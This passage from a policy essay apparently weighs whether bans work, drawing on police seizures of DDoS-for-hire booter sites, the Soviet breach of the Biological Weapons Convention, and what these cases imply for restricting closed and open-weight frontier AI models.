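*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) compared four separate counts of attacks before and after the December seizures. The last column below shows the results of the paper's statistical model, converted to percentages. The model adjusts for long-term trends and the time of year.

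| Source of the count | Attacks per week before | Attacks per week after | Simple fall | Fall in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, a network of decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot, a network of decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout, a security company (only the type of attack most associated with booters) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| The booters' own public counters | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

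Vu and colleagues put the fall at 20–40% and found that it lasted at most about six weeks. If the full drop on Hopscotch had lasted that long, its decoys would have recorded about 120,000 fewer attacks (20,000 × 6). But attacks often fall around Christmas, and two of the four counts also show a significant drop in December 2021, when there were no seizures. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on what the police achieved. Some of the researchers also helped the police choose which booters to seize, so they were not fully independent. The May seizures had no clear effect on attacks.

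More than half of the 48 booters seized in December came back under new addresses, typically within about 20 hours, according to *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post by some of the same researchers. The other 23 never came back, and the new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had. One operator tried to sell his source code, and another looked for freelance programming work. Attacks recovered mainly because other people set up small new booters.

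Earlier police action had similar effects. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, found that an FBI operation in December 2018 reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks, though Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks recovered in about six weeks. When a popular hacking forum closed its market for booters in 2016, attacks fell for 13 weeks. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Google advertisements, which cost only a few thousand pounds, warned British users that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks elsewhere continued to rise.

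APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) gives a more pessimistic account of the 2018 operation. It argues that seizing booters' websites did not help victims, because the badly configured servers that booters use to amplify their attacks stayed online. According to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), the research paper behind APNIC's article, one booter's operators had registered a spare address six months before the seizure, and within three days after it the spare was among the world's million most popular websites.

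Police have not eliminated DDoS-for-hire services. In April 2026, forces from 21 countries seized another 53 addresses and warned more than 75,000 suspected customers, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026).

This case contradicts the claim that limits on supply don't affect people who are willing to break the law. Booters' operators and customers were already breaking it, yet attacks fell when police removed the suppliers. The customers tended to be young and inexperienced, and few hid their location, so they couldn't easily build a replacement themselves. The quick recovery, however, supports the claim that criminals find substitutes. It took only weeks because a new booter needs little more than a website, some software and access to servers.

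The case can't show whether restrictions disarm defenders, because defenders lost almost nothing. A company that wants to test its own network can hire a legitimate firm to do it. Restricting a frontier model could take much more away from defenders.

Like booters, criminals who resell access to Claude or ChatGPT seem numerous, but they depend on a few suppliers. Vu and colleagues found that ten booters handled 97% of the automated requests for attacks, many of which probably came from smaller booters reselling the larger ones' services. But if Anthropic or OpenAI manages to block a reseller, the reseller can't build another frontier model in 20 hours.

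Blocking only some of the resellers' accounts might also help. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026), an online experiment, found that partly disrupting deliveries made a market less efficient and reduced sellers' earnings. Customers who pay for stolen AI access may stop trusting the sellers if it is sometimes switched off. Account bans by AI developers could therefore do some good even when banned users return, although an experiment with volunteers can't show how determined criminals would react.

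### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, promising not to develop or keep such weapons. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme, partly through an organisation called Biopreparat that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

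R Street is right that the Soviet Union signed the convention and then broke it on a huge scale. The Soviets had their own scientists, laboratories and factories, so they didn't need a supplier who might obey the convention. It also had no inspectors. An agreement to pause AI could fail in the same way if a government had enough chips and nobody could check what it did with them.

But the Soviet case doesn't show that the treaty disarmed defenders. The treaty allows countries to work with dangerous germs for protective purposes, so America could continue to develop vaccines and treatments, and treating people who have anthrax doesn't require the ability to spread it. R Street's conclusion that good actors will need AI to stop bad ones may be correct, but it has to be supported by what AI can do for defenders. The treaty restricted a means of attack without restricting the means of defence,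 which is much harder to do with a model that finds software flaws.

The Biological Weapons Convention probably affected some countries more than it affected the Soviet Union. A government that wanted biological weapons after 1972 had to hide the work and risk exposure. Nobody can count the programmes that governments never started, so the treaty's failures are easier to see than any successes.

### Which features predict whether a ban works

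These cases are too few and too different to prove a general rule, but they suggest that a ban works better when the tool has few suppliers, new suppliers need something expensive, and users can't copy it. AI models differ greatly in these respects:

| What the ban restricts | Who can supply it | What a new supplier needs | Can users make copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Companies and volunteers in dozens of countries | A skilled programmer | Yes |
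| Knowledge of how to exploit a flaw | Anyone who finds the flaw | Skill and time | Yes |
| Paid denial-of-service attacks | Dozens of websites, a few of them large | Servers and simple software | No |
| Biological weapons | Mostly governments | Laboratories and specialists | No, without similar resources |
| A closed frontier model | Its developer | Enormous computing power | No, though distillation can copy some abilities |
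| An open-weight model after its release | Anyone who has downloaded it | A copy of the weights | Yes |

Closed frontier models are far easier to restrict than encryption was. Woodward and Rogoyski report that America and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and that the cost of training the best ones grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. These barriers don't keep competitors out permanently. A Google memo leaked in 2023 warned that AI companies had "no moat", and open-weight developers have since come within months of the leaders. Restricting one closed model can therefore delay attackers for months, which is longer than the booter seizures delayed them but much shorter than most laws last.

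Developers of closed models also have an advantage that encryption companies lacked. Once PGP was on the internet, anyone who had a copy could keep using it forever. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, and can decide again who gets access each time it trains a better one. An attacker who had access to last year's model will fall behind if the developer denies him the new one and open-weight developers don't match it.

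An open-weight model is as hard to create as a closed one but very easy to copy, so a government that wants to limit its spread has to act before release. It also needs influence over the developer, and the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. The argument that restrictions disarm defenders but not criminals or adversaries applies best to a ban on using the model after its release.

The largest open-weight models won't run on an ordinary computer, so a lone criminal might have to rent a more powerful one from a company that could refuse to serve him. Booters similarly depended on American hosting companies and address registrars, which helped police with the seizures. Refusing service wouldn't stop a government or a wealthy gang with its own machines, and smaller models are improving.

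A development pause would have to control only a few suppliers, but a rival government may protect some of them, and chip export controls don't reveal what that government does with the chips it already has. A pause covering both America and China would therefore need a way to check that each side was keeping its promise, which the biological weapons treaty lacked.
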